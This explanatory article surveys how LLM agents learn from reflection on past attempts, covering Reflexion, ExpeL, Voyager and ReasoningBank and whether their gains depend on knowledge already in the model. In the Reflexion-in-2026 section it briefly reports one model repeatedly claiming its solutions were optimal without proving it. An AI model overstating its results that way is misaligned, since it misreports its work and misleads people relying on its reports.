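# Learning by Reflection in AI Agents: Does the Model Know Enough to Teach Itself?

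## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn by reflecting?

Learning by reflection is a way to improve an AI agent without retraining its model. After attempting a task, the agent reviews what it did, writes down in ordinary language what went wrong or right, and reads those notes before trying again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pattern that later systems follow, though they store the notes permanently as general lessons or reusable procedures. The method is appealing partly because people improve in much the same way. But a person who reviews a failed attempt at something they don't understand can easily draw the wrong lesson, or none, and the same can happen to a language model.

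### Models, weights and context

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one fragment at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of written examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a network of connected units in which training repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection to improve the output. These strengths are called the model's weights. Ordinary use does not change them, even if a user types for a week.

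A trained model can produce a great deal from its weights, or parameters, without looking anything up. This is called its parametric knowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in the tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that the ability to recite facts arose as a side effect of learning to predict text. So nobody has a list of the facts a given model has learned, and a model can write false statements as fluently as true ones.

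A model's other source of information is its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents, results from tools, and the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Several current Claude models have room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the tutorial's estimate. However, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows.

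A model answers using only its weights and what is in its context window. When an agent learns by reflection, it adds notes to its context window, and it has to rely mostly on the understanding in its weights to write them.

### Agents, trajectories and evaluators

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. The actions might be searches, clicks or lines of code. Software around the model, called scaffolding, carries them out and puts the results into the context window.

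Suppose a company has an agent that files expense claims. An employee gives it the paperwork for a hotel stay. The agent opens the claims system, enters the date and the amount, chooses "travel" as the category, attaches the card payment slip and submits the claim. The system rejects it with the message "supporting document not acceptable".

The full record of that attempt, called a trajectory, contains every screen the agent saw, its written reasoning, its actions and the outcome. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), accompanied by feedback *r*.

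The evaluator is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is the claims system, but it could be a set of tests for a programming task or a known answer for a quiz question. It can also be a model, including the one that made the attempt. The choice of evaluator makes a large difference to what the agent can learn. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) separates internal feedback, which usually comes from the agent's own model, from external feedback, which comes from outside and ranges from a bare pass or fail to a detailed error message. A model that revises its answer without external feedback is doing intrinsic self-correction. The expense agent is somewhat better off because it gets external feedback, but the message identifies the document as the problem and leaves out what would have been acceptable.

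### Three ways to improve an agent

Left alone, the agent will probably attach a card slip to the next hotel claim too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build agents that reset after each task and discard whatever they found out.

In the notation of Gao and colleagues, an agent's choice of action depends on θ = (ψ, C), where ψ is the underlying model and C is its context, meaning the prompt and any stored memory. The company can therefore change how the agent acts by altering either the model or its context. Gao and colleagues also count the agent's tools and overall architecture among the things that can change.

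Altering the model means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The company could fine-tune the model on several thousand past claims and their outcomes. The knowledge then becomes part of the model and takes up no space in the context window. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes that knowledge in the weights is hard to inspect, hard to delete and expensive to update, since each new fact requires more training.

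An easier option is to give the agent outside information, either by pasting the expense policy into the prompt or by giving the agent a tool to search the company's documents. The search approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Bengio and colleagues list web results and an internal company database as typical sources. In both cases, someone who knew the rule has already written it down, and the agent only has to find the passage and read it correctly.

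An agent can also write its own notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent stores experience and outcomes from its own runs, retrieves them to guide later tasks, and updates the store with the new results. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) see several advantages in improving an agent through its prompt: it avoids the computation that fine-tuning requires, a handful of experiences may be enough, and anyone can read what the agent has supposedly learned.

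Gao and colleagues write the general form of self-improvement as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where a rule *f* takes the current agent system Π, its trajectory τ and the feedback r, and returns a changed system Π′. The formula has no separate input for a policy manual or an expert, so anything new in the agent's notes has to come from the trajectory or the feedback, and the rest is the model's own interpretation. In practice the methods mix, because an agent can look up the policy during an attempt, and the text it finds becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that never looks anything up can draw only on its experience and its weights.

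### Reflections, insights and skills

After the rejection, the agent reviews its trajectory and writes: "The claim failed because the attachment was a card slip. Attach the hotel's itemised invoice instead." This note is a reflection, a text in which a model reviews a trajectory and sets out what to do differently. Du compares it to a post-mortem. The agent reads the note and resubmits the claim with the invoice, and the system accepts it.

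That note is about only one hotel bill. Shalev and colleagues stress that this kind of learning achieves little if it stops there, since many tasks never recur in the same form. A chess player cannot make an opponent repeat their moves, and a cook's mistake may use up the ingredients. As an example of a lesson that would carry over, they suggest not revisiting the same path, which should help in mazes the agent has never seen.

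This broader kind of lesson is an insight, a general statement drawn from one or more trajectories and kept for later tasks. After a rejected taxi claim and an accepted restaurant claim, the expense agent might write, "Always attach a document that lists what was bought; proof of payment is not enough." This is more useful than the first note but also riskier, because the agent has seen only three or four claims. The rule might hold only above a certain amount, or taxis might have their own rule. Du gives a similar example, in which a customer-service agent handles hundreds of returns and concludes that damaged items reported within seven days qualify for express replacement. Du warns that current methods for deriving such general rules from experience are fragile and hard to validate.

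A skill goes further and lays out a whole procedure, sometimes with code, which the agent loads when it meets a certain class of tasks. A skill for filing expenses might begin with finding the itemised invoice and end with checking that the claim's status has changed to "submitted". *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) includes in its definition when to act, which failures to watch for and how to judge that the job is complete. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) uses the word more loosely, to cover functions, plain-language instructions, packaged folders of instructions, workflow graphs and learned adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. Here, a skill means something the agent reads or runs, which excludes adapters.

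A mistake in a lesson does more harm when the lesson is applied more widely. A wrong skill can spoil every claim that follows, whereas a wrong reflection spoils only one retry. Negative transfer occurs when a lesson or skill makes an agent perform worse than it would have without one.

### Four kinds of domain knowledge

The agent tried an itemised invoice even though the rejection message did not mention one. It used some domain knowledge it already had, meaning the facts, procedures, rules of the environment and standards of success that a field of work requires.

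*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces the split between facts and procedures to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) borrows a finer scheme from education research, which divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive. Concepts can be grouped with facts here. Metacognitive knowledge, which concerns one's own thinking, is more about the model doing the reflecting than about the field it works in.

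Agents also need to know how their environment responds to actions and what counts as success. The model of an environment that Gao and colleagues use represents the first with a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state *s′* after an agent takes action *a* in state *s*. It represents the second with a reward function, R(s, a, g), which scores that action against a goal *g*. An agent could have the whole expense manual in its context window and still not know how the software behaves or what the finance department will accept.

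Each kind has a public part, which a model could have absorbed from its training text, and a private part.

| Kind of knowledge | Public example | Private example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An itemised invoice lists room, tax and extras separately | The Leeds office's cost-centre code is 4471 |
| Procedures | Convert foreign currency before entering a total | Get the project lead's approval before billing a client |
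| How the environment responds | Online forms often refuse an empty required field | Saving a draft deletes the attachment |
| What counts as success | The employee gets back the correct amount | A claim counts only once the budget holder has signed it |

No general model, however large, can have the private examples in its weights, because the text that contains them was never in its training data. The same is true of a rule the company changed last week. (The company could fine-tune a model on its own records, which is the first of the remedies above.) *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark built around companies' hidden knowledge, distinguishes the ability to compute over a company's data from the ability to know which records the company relies on and which rule applies to them. *GRASP* (2026) makes a related point about health records, databases and web interfaces. These have strict operating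 rules, so an agent's reliability depends on knowing how to act in that particular environment, and general skill with language can't replace that knowledge.

An agent may still be able to learn what is missing from its weights. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) considers business software whose behaviour depends on how each customer has configured it, and proposes agents that discover this behaviour as they work, by querying the system and inspecting its workflow definitions. How an environment responds is probably the easiest thing to learn by trial, since the agent can act and observe the result. It is harder to learn what counts as success this way. If the model evaluates its own work and is mistaken about what makes a claim good, practice can make it repeat the mistake more consistently.

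### The prior-knowledge assumption

Learning by reflection seems to assume that the model already has the domain knowledge it needs to reflect usefully. Shinn and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that useful reflection requires "a good understanding of where the model made mistakes" and the ability to turn that understanding into advice the agent can act on. They also list reliance on the model's ability to evaluate itself as one of the method's disadvantages. How much the model must know is less clear, so it helps to separate a strong form of the assumption from a weak one.

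In the strong form, the model already knows the answer and reflection only helps it remember. The hotel claim is an example. Public writing about business travel often advises keeping the itemised invoice, so a model has very likely absorbed that advice. The first prompt didn't lead the model to use it, but the rejection did. If reflection always works this way, it helps a model use what it already knows but can't teach it anything new, including anything in the table's private column.

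The weak form requires less of the model, which need not know the answer but must know enough to interpret feedback and think of tests worth running. Suppose the next claim comes back marked "invalid cost centre". The correct code is in no model's training data, but a model with a rough idea of what cost centres are can guess that the code goes with a department, open an old claim from the same office, copy its code and see whether the system accepts it. The note it then writes contains a fact the model did not know before. The model contributed a general sense of how organisations label things and of which experiment would show whether its guess was right.

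Even the weak form can fail. If the system returns only "rejected" and a dozen fields could be at fault, the model may have no basis for choosing which one to change. A false assumption may also keep it from coming up with the right test. In either case, it can still write a confident note that attributes the rejection to the wrong field.

Evidence may affect the two forms differently. If models turn out to be poor at fixing their answers without feedback, that weakens the case for the strong form but barely affects the weak one, which relies on feedback from the start. If an agent masters an environment whose rules were invented for the test, that shows it can do without the strong form, at least in that environment. Better scores on familiar tasks are much less conclusive, because the model may have recalled something it already knew or worked out something new, and a second try sometimes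 succeeds even when the model has learned nothing.

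## How does Reflexion work, and what did its experiments show?

Shinn and colleagues presented Reflexion at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. They tested it mainly on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones surpassed long ago, so the scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they varied the evaluator, the material the model could read and the model itself, and each of these changes bears on how much an agent has to know before its reflections help.

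### Three roles and a short memory

Reflexion divides the work into three roles. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes a note about it. A language model always plays the first and third roles and sometimes plays the second. In outline:

```
memory = empty
for each trial:
    trajectory = Actor(task, memory)
    score = Evaluator(trajectory)
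    if score means success: stop
    note = SelfReflection(trajectory, score, memory)
    add note to memory
    if memory holds more than Ω notes: drop the oldest
    reset the environment
```

Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the maximum number of notes, between one and three so that the prompt would fit in the context windows of the time. During a trial, the Actor can also see everything it has done so far. The reset erases that record, and in most of the experiments only the notes carry over. An Actor that writes programs also gets its previous program and the test results. The notes concern one task and are of no use after it, a limitation that ExpeL and other successors set out to change. Reflexion also differs from Self-Refine, another 2023 method, in which a model criticises and rewrites a single answer.

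Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion as a verbal form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a great many attempts and adjusts the model's weights a little after each. Reflexion instead turns the score into a paragraph of advice. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of perhaps thirty actions caused the failure, when a score of "fail" doesn't identify it. In their ideal case, the model infers that an action *aᵢ* led to later mistakes and writes that it should have taken a different action, *aᵢ′*. The trajectory shows what followed *aᵢ*, but the agent never tried *aᵢ′*, so the model has to predict its effect from what it already knows about such tasks. This prediction accounts for much of the prior knowledge that reflection needs.

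### A mug, a lamp and two trials

One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated homes that an agent explores by typing commands and reading descriptions. The agent is in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and must examine a mug with a desk lamp.

In the first trial, the agent reasons that a mug is probably in a drawer, on a desk or on a shelf. It searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1, where it sees a mug and a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then lists places where a lamp might be, although there is one in front of it. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, but writes that it has found one. It tries twice to switch it on, and the trial fails.

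The Self-Reflection model writes that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp is on desk 1, and that the agent should go there first next time. In the second trial, the agent takes three actions: it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the first failure to poor planning, because the agent looked for the two objects in the wrong order. Their log doesn't really support this, since the successful trial also takes the mug first. The useful part of the note was probably the lamp's location. No model had this fact in its weights, because it is true only of this simulated room. The agent learned it from its first trajectory, while the weights supplied the more general idea that mugs and lamps tend to be on desks. So the example fits the weak form of the prior-knowledge assumption, in which the model knows enough to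 learn from what it sees. It also suggests that a note can help even when its diagnosis is inaccurate.

### Household tasks

The full ALFWorld experiment had 134 tasks of six types, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. GPT-3 used the ReAct format, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and its prompt contained two worked examples.

ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so Reflexion needed another way to detect when an attempt had gone wrong. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions, the trial ended and the agent reflected. Reflexion also tested a language model as the judge. The comparison agents got the same resets but no notes, so extra chances alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

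Over 12 trials, Reflexion with the hand-written rule solved 130 of the 134 tasks. The paper reports a 22-percentage-point advantage over the comparison group, which stopped improving after six or seven trials. Many of that group's failures began when the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and reflection removed almost all of these failures. Notes also helped in rooms with many containers, because the agent could spread its search over several trials.

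People had supplied much of the domain knowledge. The agent had worked examples of how to phrase commands and carry out a task, a rule for detecting when an attempt was making no progress, and descriptions of the environment that showed which actions were possible. It still had to find out where things were and keep track of what it had done. The 22 points are good evidence that reflection can do that, but we can learn little from them about an agent that doesn't know how the environment works.

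The advantage may also depend on the model. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to six trials per task. The agent solved 76.1% of the tasks when it read its notes before every retry and 74.6% when it retried without them. It solved 15 tasks only with the notes and 13 only without them. The best result, 81.3%, came from hiding the notes before a random quarter of the retries, although with 134 tasks even that lead could be chance. Bai and colleagues suggest that a note can keep the agent fixed on one explanation of its failure when it would have found another solution by starting fresh.

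### Questions with known answers

HotPotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 of them in three set-ups. In the first, the model reasoned step by step using only what it had learned in training. In the second, it also had the relevant passages in its prompt. In the third, it searched Wikipedia itself. The evaluator compared each answer with the known one and reported only "correct" or "incorrect". The agent stopped retrying a question after three failures in a row.

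The authors' headline figure is a gain of 20 points. Their appendix breaks the results down by model:

| Model | Passages supplied: before → after | Own searches: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 60% → 77% | 30% → 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% → 71% | 26% → 38% |
| GPT-4 | 68% → 80% | 39% → 51% |

GPT-4 gained 12 points in both set-ups, while text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, gained 17 and 25 and finished ahead of GPT-4 in the set-up where the models did their own searching. If reflection mostly drew on what a model already knew, GPT-4 might be expected to gain the most. With 100 questions I wouldn't read much into the ranking, but these results don't suggest that gains rise steadily with a model's strength.

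When the passages are in the prompt, the agent can correct its answer only by reading them better. One question asks for a series of battles during the American Revolutionary War. The agent first named a single battle, learned that this was wrong, and then named the campaign, which was in the same passage. This is close to the strong form of the assumption, except that the answer was in the context window instead of the weights.

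Other examples raise doubts about what the notes contributed. One question was which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. The agent found the film's cast list, which includes Sam Kelly, but looked up Gorden Kaye, who isn't on it, and gave Kaye's role. On the second trial it looked up Kelly and got the answer right. Yet the reflection printed with this example was to search for Gorden Kaye, which the agent had already done on the first trial. Another question was which of two musicians had been in more bands. The agent named Pete Doherty, learned that this was wrong and switched to Jonny Craig, even though it now counted seven bands for each. With only two candidates, learning that one was wrong revealed the answer. Critics have since objected more generally to using known answers as feedback.

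Shinn and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the reflection. In the set-up with passages supplied, they gave some agents the full record of their last attempt and others that record plus a reflection, which added 8 points. They also report that without Reflexion, no agent solved a question on a later trial that it had failed on the first, even though the model's answers had some randomness. This did not hold for a later model. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five trials at 100 HotPotQA questions, plain retrying raised its score from 36% to 50%, and retrying with reflections reached 49%.

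### Programs and self-written tests

To evaluate its own work on programming problems, GPT-4 first wrote a set of tests, each with an explanation. Software discarded any that weren't valid code and kept up to six. The agent then wrote a program and ran the tests. If the program passed, the agent submitted it. Otherwise, the agent reflected and tried again, keeping one note at a time. A separate set of hidden tests determined the final mark.

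HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python programming problems, some of which Reflexion translated into Rust. The last two columns of this table show how often the model's own tests were misleading.

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed its tests | Right, among programs that failed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
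| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's lower score on MBPP Python to wrong programs that passed the tests, since the agent submits a program as soon as it passes. This explains why Reflexion missed some possible gains, but probably not why its score fell. When a wrong first draft passes, the agent submits much the same program that GPT-4 would have submitted without reflecting, so the score stays level. Reflexion also raised the score on the Rust version of MBPP, which had the same 16% rate of wrong programs passing the tests.

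The score can fall only if the agent breaks correct programs. This could happen on MBPP Python because most of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, as the last column shows. The authors considered such false alarms the lesser problem, because the model may recognise that the test is wrong and leave its program alone. The three-point drop suggests that it didn't do so often enough, though the drop might only be variation between runs.

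The same model writes both the tests and the program. If it misunderstands a problem, it may well build the same misunderstanding into its tests, and then reflecting on the results won't expose it.

The Reflexion paper also tested the method with parts removed, on the 50 Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Each step is a difference of only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but reflection helped only when the agent could run the tests and see the results. GPT-4 wrote both the tests and the reflections, so it had some useful knowledge of what a correct program should output, but the code had to be run to show where the program fell short.

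Another programming experiment helps test whether the model was only remembering solutions. It used 40 hard problems that the practice site LeetCode released after October 8, 2022, the date the paper gives as the end of GPT-4's training data. Reflexion raised the score in Python from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six if all 40 counted. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen these solutions, though it had certainly seen the general techniques, so the result favours the weak form over the strong one, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

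### An online shop and a weaker model

WebShop simulates an online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. They write that its reflections weren't helpful.

The Reflexion paper concludes that the method struggles with tasks that demand a lot of varied exploration. In ALFWorld the agent can see its possible actions, and Wikipedia searches don't have to be very precise, but a shop's search engine may handle an ambiguous phrase badly. In other words, the agent lacked knowledge of how its environment responds. A page of unsuitable products shows that the query was poor but not which words would have worked better, and a model that can't guess them has nothing useful to write in its note.

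More recent models do better, though not reliably. Bai and colleagues gave three of them six trials at each of 100 WebShop requests. GPT-5.4 nano scored 39% with plain retry and 55% with Reflexion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 45% to 51%, while GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 50% to 46%. Only GPT-5.4 nano's change is statistically clear. In one case, an agent failed all six trials with notes, but without them it chose a different product on its second trial and succeeded.

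Shinn and colleagues also tested StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, on HumanEval Python. Averaged over eight runs, it solved 26% of the problems both with and without Reflexion. They infer that the ability to explain one's own mistakes appears only in stronger models. This result supports the prior-knowledge assumption most directly, but it doesn't show what StarChat-beta was missing. The model may have written bad tests, misdiagnosed its errors, or been unable to act on good advice. Having GPT-4 write the tests or the notes for it would help distinguish these possibilities.

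### Reflexion in 2026

Researchers still use Reflexion, often as a baseline. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, tests a two-trial version on physics puzzles, with a separate Claude Sonnet model writing the note.

The results with current models depend heavily on the feedback. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing programs that solve large optimisation problems by a prescribed method. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 81 problems at the first attempt, so they had nothing to reflect on. For the others, 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh starts. When a judge model had read the code and named the defect, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent learned only that its solution wasn't good enough, it succeeded in 25 of 64.

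The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reflection, because those retries also received the previous program. Much of the advantage also comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which kept claiming that its solutions were optimal without proving it, and the judge's explanation identified exactly what to fix. Still, the gap between 41 of 44 and 25 of 64 suggests that specific feedback helps more than a bare rejection, as when an expense system names the faulty document instead of returning only "rejected".

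Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) found little benefit from Reflexion in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. They gave six models a three-note memory and had them reflect during an attempt instead of between attempts. On commands involving several household devices, five of the six scored slightly to moderately lower than the same model answering once without an agent loop. On 25 cases of recovering from faults such as power cuts, the results were mixed and the margins of error were wide.

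Similar loops have reached commercial products. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called outcomes, in which a developer writes what a good result looks like and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it. If the work falls short, the grader identifies what needs to change and the agent tries again. Anthropic reports that in its own tests this raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The developer supplies the standard of success, which Reflexion's programming agent had to work out for itself. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a companion feature, available as a research preview, in which a model reviews up to 100 past sessions and writes a revised memory for later ones. The developer can inspect the revised memory and discard it.

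## How do agents turn past attempts into lasting lessons?

A Reflexion agent may learn where the lamp is during one task, but it starts the next with an empty memory. To carry a lesson over, a system needs a way to choose what to keep from an attempt and to find it again when it is relevant to a different task. ExpeL and Voyager, both from 2023, were early solutions. They ran on the first generation of GPT-4 and its predecessors, so their scores are out of date, but later systems still build on their designs. ReasoningBank and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) followed in 2025. The four differ in what judges whether an attempt succeeded, which affects how much the model has to know.

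### Comparing failures with successes

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares its agent to a student who works through practice problems and then takes an exam with one attempt at each question. During practice, the agent tries each training task several times, using Reflexion between tries, and the environment reports whether it succeeded. The system keeps every trajectory, including the failures.

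A model then reads the trajectories and edits an initially empty list of insights. It reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes at different tasks. It can add an insight, reword one, or vote for or against one. A new insight starts with a score of two. Rewording it or voting for it adds a point, voting against it subtracts one, and an insight is deleted when its score reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues included the votes because even a successful attempt can contain poor moves that would make bad advice.

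In the exam, the agent's prompt contains the whole list of insights, along with past successes at similar tasks. Software finds these successes by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Pairing a failure with a success makes credit assignment easier. A Reflexion agent has to infer what would have worked, while ExpeL's model can often find it in the successful trajectory. If the expense agent's hotel claim was rejected with a card slip but accepted with an invoice, the difference would be easy to identify. The model would still have to determine whether taxi claims need an invoice too.

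In the tests, GPT-3.5 took the actions and GPT-4 wrote the insights. ExpeL raised the success rate on ALFWorld, the household simulation, from 40% to 59% with a single attempt per task, while Reflexion reached 54% after three retries. On HotPotQA, the Wikipedia question set, the rate rose from 28% to 39%, about level with Reflexion's 40%. On WebShop, the simulated shop where Reflexion had stalled, ExpeL only approached the lower end of Reflexion's scores.

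Practice contributed something to these lessons beyond what the model already knew. Zhao and colleagues had one agent write its insights from only the few worked examples in its prompt, without any practice, and it did no better than an agent with no insights. When an agent drew its insights from Reflexion-style reflections as well as the record of its attempts, its HotPotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, possibly because some reflections contained invented claims.

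Yet some of the insights mainly prompted the agent to use what it already knew. In ALFWorld, the agent without insights looked for a pan in drawers and cabinets and on countertops. ExpeL's agent went straight to the stove burners, apparently because of an insight that it should consider an item's "nature and its typical usage". GPT-3.5's training data surely mentioned pans on stoves, so this example fits the strong form of the prior-knowledge assumption. In HotPotQA, one insight was that the answer might be in the pages already read. With that insight, the agent gave its best guess where it would otherwise have replied "Unknown". Since "Unknown" is always wrong, guessing can raise the score even if the agent has learned nothing about the subject.

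Some insights also carried over to a different kind of task. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 adapt the HotPotQA list to FEVER, a test in which an agent uses the same Wikipedia tool to check factual claims. The success rate rose from 63% to 70%, but only to 65% when GPT-4 adapted the list without seeing examples of the new task. The general advice about searching was therefore more useful when GPT-4 could tailor it to the new task's requirements.

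### Skills written as code

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and combine them according to fixed recipes, progressing from wooden tools to stone, iron and finally diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that plays the game by writing programs and keeps the ones that work.

GPT-4 first proposes a goal suited to what the agent is carrying and what is nearby. It then writes a program to reach that goal and runs it in the game. The agent gets three kinds of feedback. The first is messages from the game, for instance that the agent needs seven more ingots to make an iron chestplate. The second is any code errors from the software that runs the program. The third comes from a separate call to GPT-4, which checks the agent's current state to decide whether it has reached the goal and, if not, suggests what to change. The agent has four rounds to revise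 its program. If the program passes the check, the agent adds it to a library of skills; otherwise it moves on to another goal.

The library indexes each program by an embedding of a short description. For a new goal, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan, and the system retrieves the five programs that best match the plan and the latest feedback. New programs can call old ones, which lets the agent build complicated skills from simple ones.

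Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. It was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs.

Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four goals it hadn't attempted before, three times each. It reached all of them, in about 20 rounds on average. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs but needed between 26 and 36 rounds, depending on the goal. For Voyager, the library mostly saved time. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, another agent, which failed all 12 runs on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's skills. Trace2Skill, a later system, also derives skills from an agent's trajectories.

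### How much did GPT-4 already know about Minecraft?

Voyager relied heavily on its models' knowledge of Minecraft, which people have written about at length online. Wang and colleagues designed the goal-setting step to draw on that knowledge. They also connected the system to a Minecraft wiki, but describe this as optional because GPT-3.5 already understood the game well, and say outside reference material would be more useful in a domain the model had not trained on.

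Their tests of modified versions of the system support this. Replacing GPT-4's goals with random ones cut the number of items found by 93%, because the agent kept attempting things it wasn't ready for. Removing GPT-4's check on whether a goal had been reached cut the number by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. Choosing goals and checking them both require knowledge of how Minecraft works, although the checking is easier because the game lists what the agent is carrying.

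The models' knowledge had gaps. GPT-4 sometimes set the goal of making a copper sword, which the game did not have, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The game could expose these mistakes because the programs wouldn't work. The check was also fallible and sometimes didn't count spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, separate what Voyager had to discover from what it already knew. They write an agent's chance of success as S = C × R × E + G. Suppose the goal is to get rotten flesh, which zombies drop. *C* is the chance that the agent meets a zombie, *R* is the chance that it then realises zombies drop rotten flesh, and *E* is the chance that it goes on to kill one. *G* covers success by any other route. GPT-4 knew about zombies and rotten flesh from its training, so *R* was close to one for Voyager. A person new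 to the game, or a model playing a game nobody had written about, would have to discover what zombies drop.

Yu and Lu (2024) tested this in *ADAM* by altering Minecraft's recipes so that what a model had read about them was no longer true. Their agent, also called ADAM, sees its actions as letters instead of names. It tries an action several times, and a language model proposes which items the action needed. The agent then removes those items one at a time and repeats the action to see which were necessary. With the altered recipes, ADAM obtained diamonds, while the other agents got no further than raw iron within the step limit.

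This supports the weak form of the assumption, but it doesn't show how much the missing knowledge hurt the other agents, because ADAM could also start each experiment with any item it had come across before when working out the recipes. Still, Voyager's success in the ordinary game is much better evidence that an agent can turn knowledge into working code than that it can learn an unfamiliar domain.

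### Learning without an answer key

ExpeL needs practice tasks in which the environment shows whether the agent succeeded. Everyday requests rarely come with that feedback. For example, someone who asks an agent for the date of their first order from a shop presumably doesn't know it, so they may not notice a wrong answer. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for this situation, in which tasks arrive one after another and nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded.

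After each task, the model that did the work reads the trajectory and the final state of the page, and decides whether it succeeded. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short explanation. The items explain why the approach worked or, after a failure, what went wrong and how to avoid it. For a new task, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and adds that task's items to the agent's prompt. At each step, the agent has to state whether it intends to use them.

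Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop and a discussion forum, and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects. The percentages are the share of tasks solved.

| Test and model | No memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
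| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

One of the shop tasks was to find the date of a customer's first purchase. The agent without memory looked at a table of recent orders and gave the most recent date. With a stored hint to look further, the agent opened the full order history and found the right date.

Learning from failures helped as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.5% of the 187 shop tasks with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from successes and failures, a difference of about six tasks. But retrieving the lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one lowered the score from 49.7% to 44.4%, which was still above the 39.0% without memory.

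The model judged its own work correctly 72.7% of the time on these tasks. That is only moderately informative, because the agent failed at least half of them, so always answering "failure" would have been right at least half the time. To see how much the errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues took the true outcomes and flipped some of them. The agent's success rate was similar whether the verdicts were 70% or 90% accurate, and highest when all were correct.

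If a wrong verdict makes little difference, much of a lesson's value may come from other sources, such as the pages recorded in the trajectory or the model's general knowledge of how websites work. For example, checking the whole order history is good advice whether or not the attempt that prompted it succeeded. A wrong verdict could do more harm when the model lacks that background knowledge and the verdict is its main source of information.

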